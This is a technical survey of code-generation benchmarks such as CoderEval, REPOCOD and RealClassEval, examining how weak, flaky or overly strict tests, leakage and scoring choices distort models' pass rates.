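Every CoderEval task comes with two descriptions, the developer's docstring and a new one written by an engineer with at least three years' experience. Yu and colleagues wanted the second partly because models had probably seen the originals in training. The originals also varied a lot in purpose. Some explained how the code worked internally, and others gave advice on using it or warned of side effects.

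The next table gives the scores with one attempt per task.

| | Python, original | Python, rewritten | Java, original | Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 9.5% | 12.3% | 13.9% | 10.7% |
| PanGu-Coder | 11.8% | 13.7% | 25.4% | 26.7% |
| ChatGPT | 21.1% | 26.6% | 35.4% | 27.0% |

Repeated runs varied by about one percentage point, too little to explain ChatGPT's gain in Python or its loss in Java. The loss changed the ranking, even though the functions and tests stayed the same. With the original Java docstrings, ChatGPT was ten points ahead of PanGu-Coder, a model with only 300 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). With the rewritten docstrings, the two were level on one attempt per task, and PanGu-Coder led by 46% to 37% on ten.

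Yu and colleagues suggest that a change of wording affects a model less if it was trained on a single programming language. PanGu-Coder had a version trained specially for Java, while CodeGen's Java version was trained on several languages. This explanation is little more than a guess, because it rests on three models that differ in size, design and training data. ChatGPT, which was also trained on many languages, improved in Python with the changed wording.

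Contamination could explain the Java result if the original comments helped ChatGPT recall the original code. The rewritten docstrings did better in Python, which counts against this, but they were also much closer to the originals than in Java. By one measure of shared wording, the two versions overlapped by 55% in Python and 27% in Java. Alternatively, the engineers may have left out details that the Java tests check. Finding out would require reading the failed code alongside both descriptions.

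### Running code with a known grade

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used CoderEval to measure how well language models judge code without running it. The best model accepted as correct half of the Java code that failed its tests. To check that the test results were reliable, they first ran the tests on code whose correct result they already knew.

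The auditors first ran the tests on the developers' own code, which should pass. It failed in 20 Java tasks and 39 Python tasks. They then ran the tests on functions with a signature and an empty body, which passed in 9 Java tasks. Java doesn't compile an empty body for a method that must return a value, so these methods presumably change something, such as an object or a file, and the tests didn't check for the change.

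For methods that return a value, the researchers wrote a one-line dummy, such as "return null" or "return 0". These dummies passed the tests for another 17 Java tasks. In Python they always used "return None", because Python functions don't declare a return type, and it passed the tests for one task. In total, Crupi and colleagues dropped 86 of the 460 tasks, leaving 184 in Java and 190 in Python.

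For a Java method that returns a number, the audit used a dummy that also returned a number. For a Python function that returns a number, the dummy returned only None, which almost any check would reject. If Crupi and colleagues had also tried 0, False and an empty list, more Python tasks might have failed the audit, so the results don't show that the Python tests are stronger.

These tests are weak even though Yu and colleagues aimed for 100% branch coverage. Tests can reach full branch coverage without checking any result. A test may also check the result only in cases where the right answer is null or 0.

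Submitting empty bodies and dummy returns for all 230 Java tasks would have passed 26 of them, or 11.3%. CodeGen scored 13.9%. A score in that range is hard to tell apart from no ability, though it doesn't show that CodeGen passed mainly on those 26 tasks.

The audit could raise or lower a model's score. ChatGPT's published Java score is 35.4%, or about 81 of the 230 tasks. If it passed all 26 tasks with weak tests, it solved 55 of the 184 tasks that remain, or 30%. If it passed none of those 26, it solved 81 of the 184, or 44%. Both calculations assume that it never passed a task in which the developer's code fails. The published Python score of 21.1% could rise to about 26% at most.

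### Why a developer's code might fail its tests

Crupi and colleagues don't give a cause for the 59 failures. Yu and colleagues had accepted only functions that passed their projects' tests. They then added their own tests and converted the old ones to a new format, and an error in either step could make correct code fail.

The environment may also have changed. A newer version of a library can return something slightly different, and a test may depend on today's date or on a website that has since closed. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports problems of this kind with DevEval, a similar benchmark that comes without a ready-made environment. In the environment the researchers set up themselves, 209 of the 1,825 reference solutions failed their tests.

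CoderEval comes with a ready-made environment, which should make such failures rarer but can't rule them out. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) describes reruns of developers' patches from three benchmarks on four types of machine. In one benchmark, two of the 140 tasks never ran because the packaged environment lacked software they needed. In a second benchmark, at least one task finished on one type of machine but not on another.

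In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), three of the same researchers repeated the audit for Java and reported the same 20 failures. This makes a one-off glitch unlikely, but a fault in the environment would also recur if both audits used the same environment. The researchers found three more tasks with flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Excluding these tasks reduced the Java set to 181.

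A researcher could separate these causes by running the developer's code in the original environment and in a fresh one, then reading the error messages. A missing package or a refused network connection suggests a problem with the environment, while a wrong value in both environments suggests a problem with the test. Without this comparison, we can't say how many of the 59 tasks are faulty and how many would work on another computer.

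Either way, a model can't be graded fairly on a task if the developer's own code fails it. Crupi and colleagues dropped such tasks. The researchers who used DevEval kept all 209 of theirs and counted them as failures for every system, to cover the full benchmark. That treats the systems equally, but none of them could have scored above 88.5%, and a reader who doesn't know this will underestimate them.

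### From a few checks to a procedure

The checks need no human judgment and little computing time, so anyone building or using a benchmark like this can run them before testing a model. The last row of the table adds mutation testing to look for weaknesses that are harder to spot.

| Code to run | Expected result | What a surprise means | Surprises in CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's body, several times | Passes every time | A faulty or flaky test, or a broken environment | 20 Java, 39 Python; later 3 flaky Java tasks |
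| An empty body | Fails | The tests don't check what the function changes | 9 Java |
| A trivial return of the right type | Fails | The tests don't check the returned value properly | 17 Java, 1 Python |
| The developer's body with small faults | Fails for most faults | The tests miss certain kinds of mistake | Not part of the audit |

Tests need to be checked against the reference before the faults they catch are counted, because a test that fails whatever code it runs would also reject every empty body and every planted fault, and would look excellent. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems write tests, therefore discards any test that fails on the reference before it counts the faults. It runs each set of tests on the reference three times and removes the tests whose results vary.

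Tasks that survive the first three checks can still have weak tests, because models' mistakes are usually subtler than an empty body. Crupi and colleagues read some of the cases where a language model and CoderEval's tests disagreed about whether code was correct, and found a few where the tests had passed code that the model had rightly rejected.

### Planting faults

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the reference implementation, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught (or "killed") the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught:

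mutation score = mutants caught / all mutants

Here is how the online shop's one test for averageRating (reviews of 3 and 5 stars, expected answer 4.0) does against four mutants:

| Change to the developer's body | Result of the test | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the stars instead of adding them | Gets −4.0 | Yes |
| Remove "(double)", so that Java divides in whole numbers | Gets 4.0 | No |
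| Return 1.0 instead of 0.0 when there are no reviews | Gets 4.0 | No |
| Remove the check for an empty list | Gets 4.0 | No |

The tests catch 1 of the 4 mutants, a score of 25%. Each missed mutant suggests a test to add. A test with reviews of 4 and 5 stars and an expected answer of 4.5 catches the second mutant. A test with a product that has no reviews and an expected answer of 0.0 catches the other two, which raises the score to 100%.

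However, the test that expects 0.0 is less fair than the one that expects 4.5, because it would reject code that returns NaN, which the comment also allows. The comment specifies an average, and 4.5 is the average of 4 and 5. Because mutants are made from the developer's code, a researcher who adds tests until every mutant fails will end up testing the developer's unstated choices as well as the requirements. The added tests reduce false acceptances but can add false rejections.

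Some mutants can't be caught by any test. For example, a method might find the largest whole number in a list by replacing its current candidate whenever the next number is greater. A mutant that also replaces the candidate when the two numbers are equal always returns the same answer. Such mutants are called equivalent, and no tool can identify all of them, for the same reason that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. The best possible score may therefore be below 100%.

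*SWE-ABS* (2026) uses equivalent mutants to find tests that are too strict. If a test rejects a mutant that behaves as it should, *SWE-ABS* instructs a language model to rewrite the test so that both the mutant and the developer's patch pass.

Mutation scores are more informative about tests than coverage is, and the two can differ substantially. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) has 185 Python tasks with tests that cover 97.0% of branches. These tests caught 3,311 of 4,008 mutants, or 82.6%, and at least one mutant survived in 154 of the tasks. The researchers didn't check for equivalent mutants, which no test can catch, so the tests are somewhat better than the score suggests.

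Siddeeq and colleagues also had a second person try to break each task by hand. In an early set of 138 tasks, the reviewer found a wrong solution that passed the tests in 59, and tests that checked for something the description didn't state in 28. After repairing the tasks, the researchers graded the same model-written programs again. Of 1,890 grades, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the average score hardly moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Faulty tasks can therefore badly distort comparisons between models even when the average looks stable. The tasks were written for the benchmark, not taken from real projects, so the proportions may not carry over to CoderEval.

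### RepoMasterEval, with numbers

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *RepoMasterEval*, used mutation testing on code from six real projects, three in Python and three in TypeScript. For each task, they removed code that the project's tests already ran, either a whole function or a few lines from the middle of one. They gave the model the code before and after the gap and up to five similar pieces of code from other files, but no task description. The benchmark has 115 Python tasks and 173 TypeScript tasks.

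The researchers made mutants using 16 kinds of change, such as swapping a plus for a minus, altering a constant or deleting a statement. When the tests missed a mutant, the researchers wrote new tests, partly with the help of a GPT model, and ran the mutants again. They say they repeated this until the tests caught every mutant, but some survived, according to the final scores.

| | Python, before | Python, after | TypeScript, before | TypeScript, after |
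|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 71% | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| Mutation score | 73.6% | 84.5% | 58% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base, pass rate | 43.5% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 30.6% |
| CodeQwen, pass rate | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder 2, pass rate | 20.9% | 16.5% | 19.1% | 17.3% |

The mutation scores rose by more than ten points, but coverage barely changed because the existing tests already ran the removed code. The new tests tried more inputs or checked more of the results. Someone tracking only coverage would have seen little benefit from adding them.

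The new TypeScript tests reduced the number of passes for DeepSeek-Coder-Base, the best of the six models, from about 65 to 53, so nearly a fifth of the code that had passed now failed. The new tests didn't change the models' ranking in either language, but DeepSeek-Coder-Base's lead over CodeQwen in TypeScript shrank from 7.5 points to 3.4. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop is now more interesting than the scores.

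Wu, Peng and colleagues interpret the lower pass rates as evidence that the new tests work. The mutation scores support this, but the pass rates alone don't, because adding tests can never raise a pass rate. A test that requires an arbitrary detail of the developer's code would also have lowered it. That risk is greater than usual here because the models had no description and had to infer from the surrounding code what the missing code should do. Someone would have to read the dozen or so TypeScript solutions that passed the old tests and failed the new ones to determine whether the solutions were wrong or the tests were too strict.

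GPT-4 passed 82.3% of HumanEval but only 22.6% of the Python tasks and 5.2% of the TypeScript tasks, well behind much smaller models. The researchers read some of its output and found that it often repeated the code before the gap or added explanations, which caused syntax errors in the file. Better tests could not have revealed this, because the code failed before any test could check what it did.

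## REPOCOD: the projects' own test suites in place of text similarity

The CoderEval and RepoMasterEval teams wrote extra tests for the code they used, which is slow and can introduce errors. Researchers can avoid that work by comparing the text of generated code with the developer's version without running it, or by choosing functions that their projects already test heavily. Purdue University's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* presents REPOCOD, a Python benchmark whose creators rejected text comparison as misleading and used the projects' own test suites.

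### Scoring code by its text

Exact match is the simplest text score. It is 1 if the generated code is identical to the reference implementation, character for character, and 0 otherwise.

Levenshtein similarity gives partial credit. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The usual normalized version is

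similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

Suppose the online shop has a method that takes the number of units left, n, and reports whether a product is in stock. The developer's body is `return n > 0;`, which has 13 characters including spaces. Here is how two other bodies score against it:

| Generated body | Behaviour | Exact match | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return n >= 0;` | Wrong: reports a sold-out product as in stock | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1/14 = 0.93 |
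| `if (n < 1) { return false; } return true;` | Same as the developer's for every n | 0 | 31 | 1 − 31/41 = 0.24 |

Turning the correct 41-character body into the reference takes 28 deletions and three substitutions, while the wrong body needs only one deletion. Levenshtein similarity therefore scores the wrong body higher, and both bodies fail exact match.

CodeBLEU tries to take account of how code is built. It is a weighted average of four scores, usually with equal weights:

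CodeBLEU = ¼ × (shared word sequences + shared word sequences with extra weight on keywords + matching syntax + matching data flow)

The syntax score compares the structures that a parser finds in the two pieces of code, and the data-flow score compares which variables get their values from which others. Renaming a variable therefore lowers the score less than it would if the metric compared only words. But CodeBLEU doesn't run the code either. The REPOCOD researchers illustrate the problem with two pairs of lines from RepoBench, an older benchmark. The lines in the first pair do the same thing and differ only in the name of a loop variable, but CodeBLEU gives them 58 out of 100. In the second pair, changing a neural network layer's size from 64 to 176 produces a different network, yet the score is 77.

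### What similarity scores can still show

Corso and colleagues computed Levenshtein similarity and CodeBLEU for the Java methods their inspectors had graded. Even the correct methods differed greatly from the developers' text. Tabnine's correct methods were the closest, with a median CodeBLEU of 0.528. The medians for code that compiled but was wrong were near 0.1.

Correct methods had higher similarity scores on average, presumably because most wrong methods were wrong in more than one character. Similarity would still have been a poor way to grade any single method. A pass mark of 0.528 would have failed about half of Tabnine's correct methods and more than half of those from each of the other tools.

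Tabnine's lead is also hard to interpret. Corso and colleagues suggest that Tabnine and Copilot were trained on code from more developers, and so on more coding styles. But Tabnine generated only 13 correct methods, compared with Copilot's 32. If those 13 were mostly short and simple, there were fewer ways to write them, so Tabnine's code would have resembled the developers' even without more varied training data.

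Similarity scores are more useful for questions about text. According to the inspectors, correct methods often needed renamed variables, reordered statements or calls to existing code to match the project's style. A similarity score roughly indicates how much rewriting that involves, though Corso and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure the effort. A very high score on a long function can also be a sign of contamination.

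Researchers still use text scores where a benchmark has no tests. *RepoScope* (2025) uses tests to grade code on CoderEval and DevEval, but uses exact match and edit similarity for 1,600 tasks from the RepoEval benchmark, in which the model completes a call to project code. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) uses tests on the 355 problems in the RepoExec benchmark, and adds a narrower comparison that checks only whether the generated code calls the intended dependencies. This check can reveal when a model rewrites a helper function the project already has, which tests would normally miss.

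### How REPOCOD chooses functions and tests

REPOCOD has 980 functions from 11 popular projects, including scikit-learn (machine learning), Astropy (astronomy) and Flask (websites). The model gets the signature and docstring and has to write the whole body. Of the functions, 50.8% need code from other files in the project. The functions are fairly complicated, with an average cyclomatic complexity of 9, three times that of averageRating.

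The projects contribute very unequal numbers of functions. *TENET* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports pass rates for each project that imply 314 tasks from scikit-learn and only 26 from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Scikit-learn tasks therefore account for nearly a third of any REPOCOD score. The projects also differ a lot in difficulty. The paper's system passed 72% of the Flask tasks and 31% of the pylint tasks.

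Like the CoderEval team, the researchers grade each function with only the tests relevant to it. To find them, they ran the project's whole test suite with the developer's function in place, then again with the function disabled so that any call to it raised an error. The relevant tests are those that passed the first time and failed the second. The researchers then put the model's version into the project, where it has to pass all of these tests.

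This procedure rules out some of the faults that Crupi and colleagues found in CoderEval. The developer's code passes every relevant test, at least on the machine where the researchers ran it, and every task has tests that reach the function. But disabling a function breaks nearly every test that calls it, including tests that ignore the result. The procedure therefore shows that the tests cover the function, but not that they check what it returns. Dummy return values, like those in Crupi and colleagues' audit, would have been a stricter check.

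### What 314 tests per function amount to

REPOCOD has an average of 313.5 developer-written tests per task, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. But Hu and colleagues get the REPOCOD figure by counting a test once for each input it runs on, and Python developers often run the same test function on dozens of inputs. Counting each function only once, Hu and colleagues find 68 per task.

Many of the 68 tests probably run the same parts of the function. Hu and colleagues found that three tests picked at random covered 71% of the developer's function on average, and three well-chosen ones covered 79%. The other tests may still be valuable for trying unusual inputs, or they may run the function only because something else they are testing calls it.

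One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how a large test suite can be both too strict and too lenient. The scikit-learn function log_loss measures how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from the right answers. Its docstring describes the predictions as a table with one column per class. An AI agent given the docstring and the surrounding project assumed there would be at least two columns, since sorting things into one class is pointless. But scikit-learn's developers also wanted the function to accept a single column holding the probability of "yes" in a yes-or-no question, and the agent's code failed on such a table.

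Hu and colleagues say that the agent could not have inferred this requirement from the information it had, so the test suite was too strict given the docstring. This is the same problem as the missing null check in Copilot's tolerations method, except that here the requirement is explicit in a test.

The test that exposes the problem is weak. It supplies three predictions in a single column and checks only that the result is a finite number, so on its own it would accept a function that always returned 0.

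Other tests reach log_loss through backprop, which scikit-learn uses to train neural networks. These tests fail if log_loss crashes, but one that trains a network and checks its predictions may well pass if log_loss is only slightly off. Passing a large suite written by developers is good evidence that a function won't break the project in the ways those developers thought of. The number of tests is much weaker evidence that anyone checked the function's own result.

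### Scores, and what each system could see

The original study tested ten models, and none passed more than 30% of the tasks on the first attempt. The table lists some of these now outdated results alongside later ones.

| Model | System | Developers' tests shown | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finds project code that shares words with the task | None | 27.35% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Gets the rest of the file | None | 27.04% |
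| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gets the rest of the file | None | 19.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TENET, an agent that searches the project | None | 29.90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TENET | Up to three | 49.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | RepoCoder | Three | 26.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-Agent, a general coding agent | Three | 59.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | TENET | Up to three | 69.08% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored from 26% to 69% depending on the software around it. RepoCoder follows a fixed routine, while the agents can explore the project and correct their own work. A low score with RepoCoder therefore doesn't mean that the model couldn't write the functions. Newer models have overtaken Claude Sonnet 4 since its release in 2025, so 69% isn't the current limit.

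No single way of finding context was best for all the older models. The leaderboard lists GPT-4o with sparse retrieval, which matches words; DeepSeek-V2.5 with the rest of the file; and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with dense retrieval, which finds code with a similar meaning by comparing lists of numbers that a model computes from the text.

The later scores are not comparable with the early ones, because Hu and colleagues showed every system in their main comparison some of the developers' tests. They argue that this is realistic, since many programmers write tests before code. But those tests came from the same suites used to grade the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) avoids this overlap by writing its own tests before the code, without seeing the developers' tests.

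Their experiments with DeepSeek-V3 show roughly how much the tests helped. With no tests, the agent passed 29.90% of the tasks. When it could see up to three tests before writing its first version but couldn't use them to repair the code afterwards, it passed 36.93%, which is 69 more tasks. Some of the difference will be chance, but it is roughly what one would expect if a fair number of docstrings omit something the tests require. When the agent could also run the tests and fix its code, it passed 49.18%.

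Giving the agent the full test suite for each function didn't help. Its pass rate was only 33.06%, perhaps because the important tests got lost among the others. The choice of tests also mattered, since the pass rate with three random tests was 32.86%. This weakens the claim that TENET is the best agent, because in the comparison using Claude Sonnet 4, TENET got selected tests while its rivals got random ones. TENET led SWE-Agent by 9.5 points in that comparison, and with DeepSeek-V3, test selection alone raised the pass rate by 16 points.

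A system that isn't given the tests may still find them. Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpecAgent* that REPOCOD removes the function but leaves its tests and the code that calls it in the project, where a search for related code can find them. They call this future context leakage, because in ordinary development nobody calls a function that doesn't exist yet.

They used an AI agent to produce versions of the projects without such traces, removing imports, comments and nearby logic as well as the calls. Their own system, with the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 34.29% on the original projects and 27.96% on the cleaned ones. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because on the cleaned projects the system had to gather its context before it knew which function it would write.

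Whether leakage is a fault depends on what the score is for. A programmer replacing an existing function can read its callers and tests. But if a model has read the tests, passing them is weaker evidence that its code is correct on other inputs.

Ma and colleagues also tested how much a model could gain from better context. They let an agent read the developer's implementation and choose the most useful code from the rest of the project, without passing on the implementation itself. With this context, the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 40.20% of tasks, up from 16.22%. It still failed three tasks in five, so missing context was only part of its problem. The remaining failures could be due to the model's ability, gaps in the docstrings or overly strict tests, and the experiment can't separate these.

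The figure of 40% is not a firm ceiling for small models. *ProjAgent* (Chen, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) reports 41.14% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from 2024, which was not shown any tests. The system looks for functions that go through similar steps, even if their names and purposes differ. The same model scored 26.58% with word matching and 28.83% with dense retrieval. These numbers need some caution because 41.14% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 980, and the paper gives two different results for Astropy, 21.16% in the text and 41.14% in a table.

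Scores are much higher on RepoEval's 373 function-writing tasks, which also use the projects' existing tests, than on REPOCOD. With Claude Sonnet 4, TENET passed 81.77% and RepoCoder 53.08%, about twice RepoCoder's REPOCOD score. Benchmarks built from real functions and their projects' tests can therefore differ widely in difficulty.

### Three other benchmarks built on existing tests

DevEval, EvoCodeBench and YABLoCo also take functions from real projects and grade them with tests, but they choose the functions differently.

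| | REPOCOD | DevEval | EvoCodeBench | YABLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Python | Python | C and C++ |
| Functions | 980 | 1,874 | 275 | 215 |
| Projects | 11 | 117 | 25 | 4 |
| Functions per project | 89 | 16 | 11 | 54 |
| Author of the description | The project's developers | People working on the benchmark | A language model | The project's developers |

DevEval and EvoCodeBench match the proportion of standalone and non-standalone functions in real repositories. They also draw their tasks from many more projects than REPOCOD does, so their scores depend less on one team's habits. REPOCOD's few, heavily tested projects provide more tests per function, but code from less popular projects may be quite different.

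DevEval and EvoCodeBench use rewritten descriptions. Rewriting can fill gaps like the one in log_loss, because someone who has read the developer's code can mention the single-column case. The model then gets a clearer task than a programmer who has only the docstring, so a higher pass rate may partly reflect the better description.

YABLoCo (2025) extends the approach to projects of 200,000 to 2 million lines. As in Java, wrong names and types make the code invalid.

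Using existing tests without checking them can distort scores, as DevEval shows. *RepoScope* found that some of the benchmark's reference solutions failed their own tests and that some tasks pointed to the wrong lines of a file. It removed 132 tasks and used the remaining 1,742. A system that solved every valid task would score 100% under *RepoScope*'s rules but only 88.5% in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, which kept the failing tasks.

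## RealClassEval: tests generated from the developer's code

REPOCOD takes its functions from projects with unusually thorough tests, but many public projects have few tests or tests that no longer run. Researchers can still use code from these projects by having a program write new tests, with the developer's code supplying the expected results. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, did this for RealClassEval, a benchmark of 400 real Python classes (a class bundles data with the methods that work on it). Language models passed 84% to 89% of the tests on classes that people had written for a benchmark, but only about 25% to 34% on the real ones. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the models' poor handling of classes and objects. Missing project code and the generated tests could also explain part of it.

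### How a generator gets its expected results

RealClassEval's tests come from Pynguin, a free test generator for Python. Lukasczyk and Fraser (2022), in *Pynguin*, describe how it works:

1. Pynguin reads a module (usually one Python file) and lists its functions and classes and the types of input they need.
2. It builds tests by choosing a function, making up values for its inputs and calling it. If an input has to be an object, Pynguin first builds one by calling other code.
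3. It runs the tests, measures their coverage, and keeps varying them to reach new branches until it has covered everything or run out of time.
4. It runs the finished tests on the developer's code and records what comes back as the expected results.

Step 4 supplies the oracle. The resulting tests are called regression tests, and they help a developer check whether a change to the code alters its behaviour. They are riskier for grading a model that wrote its code from a description, because they check what the developer's code does, whether or not the developer intended it.

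The averageRating method from the online shop shows what can go wrong:

| Developer's body | Generated input | Recorded result | What the test wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | A product without reviews | 0.0 | Code that returns NaN, which the comment allows |
| With "(double)" left out by mistake | Reviews of 4 and 5 stars | 4.0 | Code that returns 4.5, the right answer |

In the first row, the developer's choice on a point the comment leaves open has become a requirement. In the second, a bug has.

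Lukasczyk and Fraser give the example of a function that takes the lengths of a triangle's three sides and returns whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. One generated test calls it with 4271, 4271 and −3706 and expects "Isosceles triangle". A more robust function that rejected negative lengths would fail this test. If the developer hasn't written type hints, Pynguin has to guess the types, and it may call the function with the same list of words three times and record "Equilateral triangle" as the right answer. Lukasczyk and Fraser include this test as a warning, because it runs without errors and adds to coverage but makes no sense.

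Generated tests can also require code to crash where the developer's code did. According to the *Generating Assertions* page of Pynguin's documentation, the generator checks whether the developer's code raised an error deliberately. If the error seems accidental, Pynguin marks the test as one that must fail, so code that handles the input without crashing is graded as wrong. The mark is meant as a hint that a person should look at the test, but a benchmark that runs hundreds of generated test suites may not have anyone to do that. Corso and colleagues' inspectors, by contrast, gave full credit to code with extra defensive checks.

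### Four hundred classes and seven models

Half of RealClassEval's classes come from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of GitHub code that many developers have used to train code models. The other half come from projects created after 31 March 2025, later than the models' training data. Rahman and colleagues kept projects with at least 10 stars and 50 commits, a standard software licence and a clear structure. This reduced the older projects from 13,590 to 2,970 and the newer ones from 91,048 to 1,735. They then left out classes with complicated dependencies and drew 200 classes at random from each group.

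RealClassEval reduces each class to a skeleton, which keeps the class name, method signatures and docstrings but omits the code inside the methods. Each model received the skeleton and an instruction to write the whole class, with nothing else from the project. The seven models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Codestral. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has had several successors, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

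The hand-made classes came from ClassEval, an earlier benchmark of 100 classes that need little or no outside code.

### What the 25% to 34% counts

The percentages are pass rates, which Rahman and colleagues define for each class as the number of tests passed divided by the total number of tests for that class. A class that passes three of its four tests therefore scores 75%, even though it has at least one fault according to those tests. A model that passes every test for one class and none for another could score 50% across the two, the same as a model that passes half the tests for each.

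The published ranges also seem to pool the tests from all the classes, which gives more weight to classes with many tests. In those ranges, the lowest ClassEval score is about 84% and the highest real-class score is about 34%, so each model's two scores should differ by at least 50 points. The pooled gaps are consistent with this, at 52 to 62 points, but when Rahman and colleagues average over classes instead, the gap for one model is only 44 points.

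Neither calculation gives the share of classes that a model got completely right. That share can't be higher than the average over classes, where partly solved classes also add to the score, but it could be much lower. The scores are therefore not comparable with pass@1 on REPOCOD, where a function counts only if it passes every test.

Rahman and colleagues treat passed tests as correct implementations in one place. They estimate that better docstrings and retrieval together would add about 0.19 passed tests per class, and convert this into 190 more correct implementations for every 1,000 classes. The estimate implies 190 more passed tests, which might not make any more classes fully correct.

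### Missing project code

Rahman and colleagues argue that if a model can't reliably write a single class, better access to the rest of the project won't fix the problem. Their experiment can't test this because no model had that access.

In one of the paper's examples, a class called SubdomainMiddleware works out which subdomain a website visitor has asked for. According to its docstring, one method returns the domain used to identify the subdomain. The developer's body for that method is a single line that calls get_domain(), a function from outside the class. A model can write something sensible, such as code that reads the domain from the website's settings, but the skeleton doesn't show that get_domain() exists or what it returns.

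The researchers find support for their view in RepoClassBench, a 2024 benchmark of real classes. Its baseline scores were 24% to 34%, almost the same as the researchers' own, even though its models worked from different descriptions and had some project context. But scores on RepoClassBench rose by 40 to 54 points when the models could use tools to look things up in the project and correct their code. Some of that gain will have come from the extra attempts, but its size makes it unlikely that the models lacked the basic ability to write the classes. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Rahman and colleagues accept that missing context probably accounts for part of the gap.

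In the researchers' statistical model, the length and complexity of the generated code had small effects compared with whether a class was real or hand-made.

### Lower coverage points the other way

Pynguin's tests covered 93.2% of branches in ClassEval and only 58.7% in RealClassEval. This low coverage is a weakness of the benchmark, but it can't directly explain the low scores. The tests miss any mistakes in the branches they don't cover, which should make them easier to pass.

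The low coverage may be a sign that the tests use unrealistic inputs. A generator that can't build the complicated objects a class expects will reach fewer branches, and its tests are more likely to use strange inputs like the triangle with sides made of words. The exact coverage figures are also uncertain. When the researchers tried to reproduce ClassEval's coverage, missing packages lowered their measurement, and they suspect the same happened with the real classes.

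### Names the skeleton leaves out

A class usually stores its data in attributes, which Python developers typically create in the constructor, the method that sets up a new object. The skeleton omits the constructor's code, including the attribute names, but Pynguin's tests can still refer to those names.

Pynguin's *Quickstart* tutorial, for example, generates tests for a queue with a maximum size, whose constructor creates attributes called max, head, tail, size and data. A skeleton would show only the signatures of the constructor and the four other methods, which add an item, remove one, and report whether the queue is empty or full. Six of the seven generated tests check attributes that the skeleton would hide, for instance whether head is 0 in a new queue and whether data is a particular kind of array.

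Suppose a model writes a queue that works correctly but calls its maximum size "capacity" and keeps the items in an ordinary list. The queue fails six of the seven tests. The seventh passes only if creating a queue of size zero raises an AssertionError, so if the queue raises the more usual ValueError, it scores 0%.

The tutorial's tests come from a mode that discards any check that catches no mutants. Rahman and colleagues used a simpler mode without this filter, which would keep at least as many checks of this kind. The queue example shows that Pynguin can write such tests, but the queue isn't one of their 400 classes, so the example doesn't show how often such tests decided a grade in RealClassEval.

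### What the errors can and can't settle

The next table shows how the failed tests divide up by type of error.

| Error | ClassEval | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | 71.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| AttributeError | 2.1% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| TypeError | 2.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| NameError | 14.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All others | 9.3% | 23.0% | 12.7% |

An AssertionError usually means that the code returned a wrong answer. An AttributeError usually means that an object lacks the requested method or attribute, and a TypeError usually means that an operation received a value of the wrong type. So most failures on ClassEval were wrong answers, while most tests on the real classes stopped before they could check an answer.

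Rahman and colleagues take the AttributeErrors as evidence that models have a poor grasp of how objects work. They may be right, but the same error could come from a faulty test, such as one that reads a max attribute that a correct queue doesn't have. It could also come from a lack of context, when the code calls a method that doesn't exist on a project object the model couldn't see.

TypeErrors are just as ambiguous. One of the tutorial's triangle tests passes in a blank object, the number −2898 and None, and expects "Scalene triangle". A function that adds two sides to check whether the triangle is possible would raise a TypeError and fail the test, even though it is better than the developer's version.

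NameErrors are rare on the real classes, which counts against one form of the missing-context explanation. If models had often guessed at project functions such as get_domain() and called them without importing them, NameErrors should be much more common.

The published tables count errors by type but don't show where each one arose, which is needed to separate the causes. An AttributeError raised on a line of the test suggests a hidden name, while one raised inside the model's code suggests a mistake or a wrong guess about the project.

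The researchers read some of the test suites and found simple comparisons in ClassEval's tests and complicated checks of object types in RealClassEval's, which they regard as a sign of how demanding real code is. But Pynguin adds a type check whenever it can't compare an object directly, so some of this complexity comes from the generator. Pynguin also generated the tests for both older and newer projects, so the researchers can't be right in suggesting that newer projects produce more AssertionErrors because developers now test more explicitly. It is unclear whether the ClassEval scores come from Pynguin's tests or from the ones people wrote for that benchmark. If people wrote them, the main result compares two kinds of tests as well as two kinds of classes.

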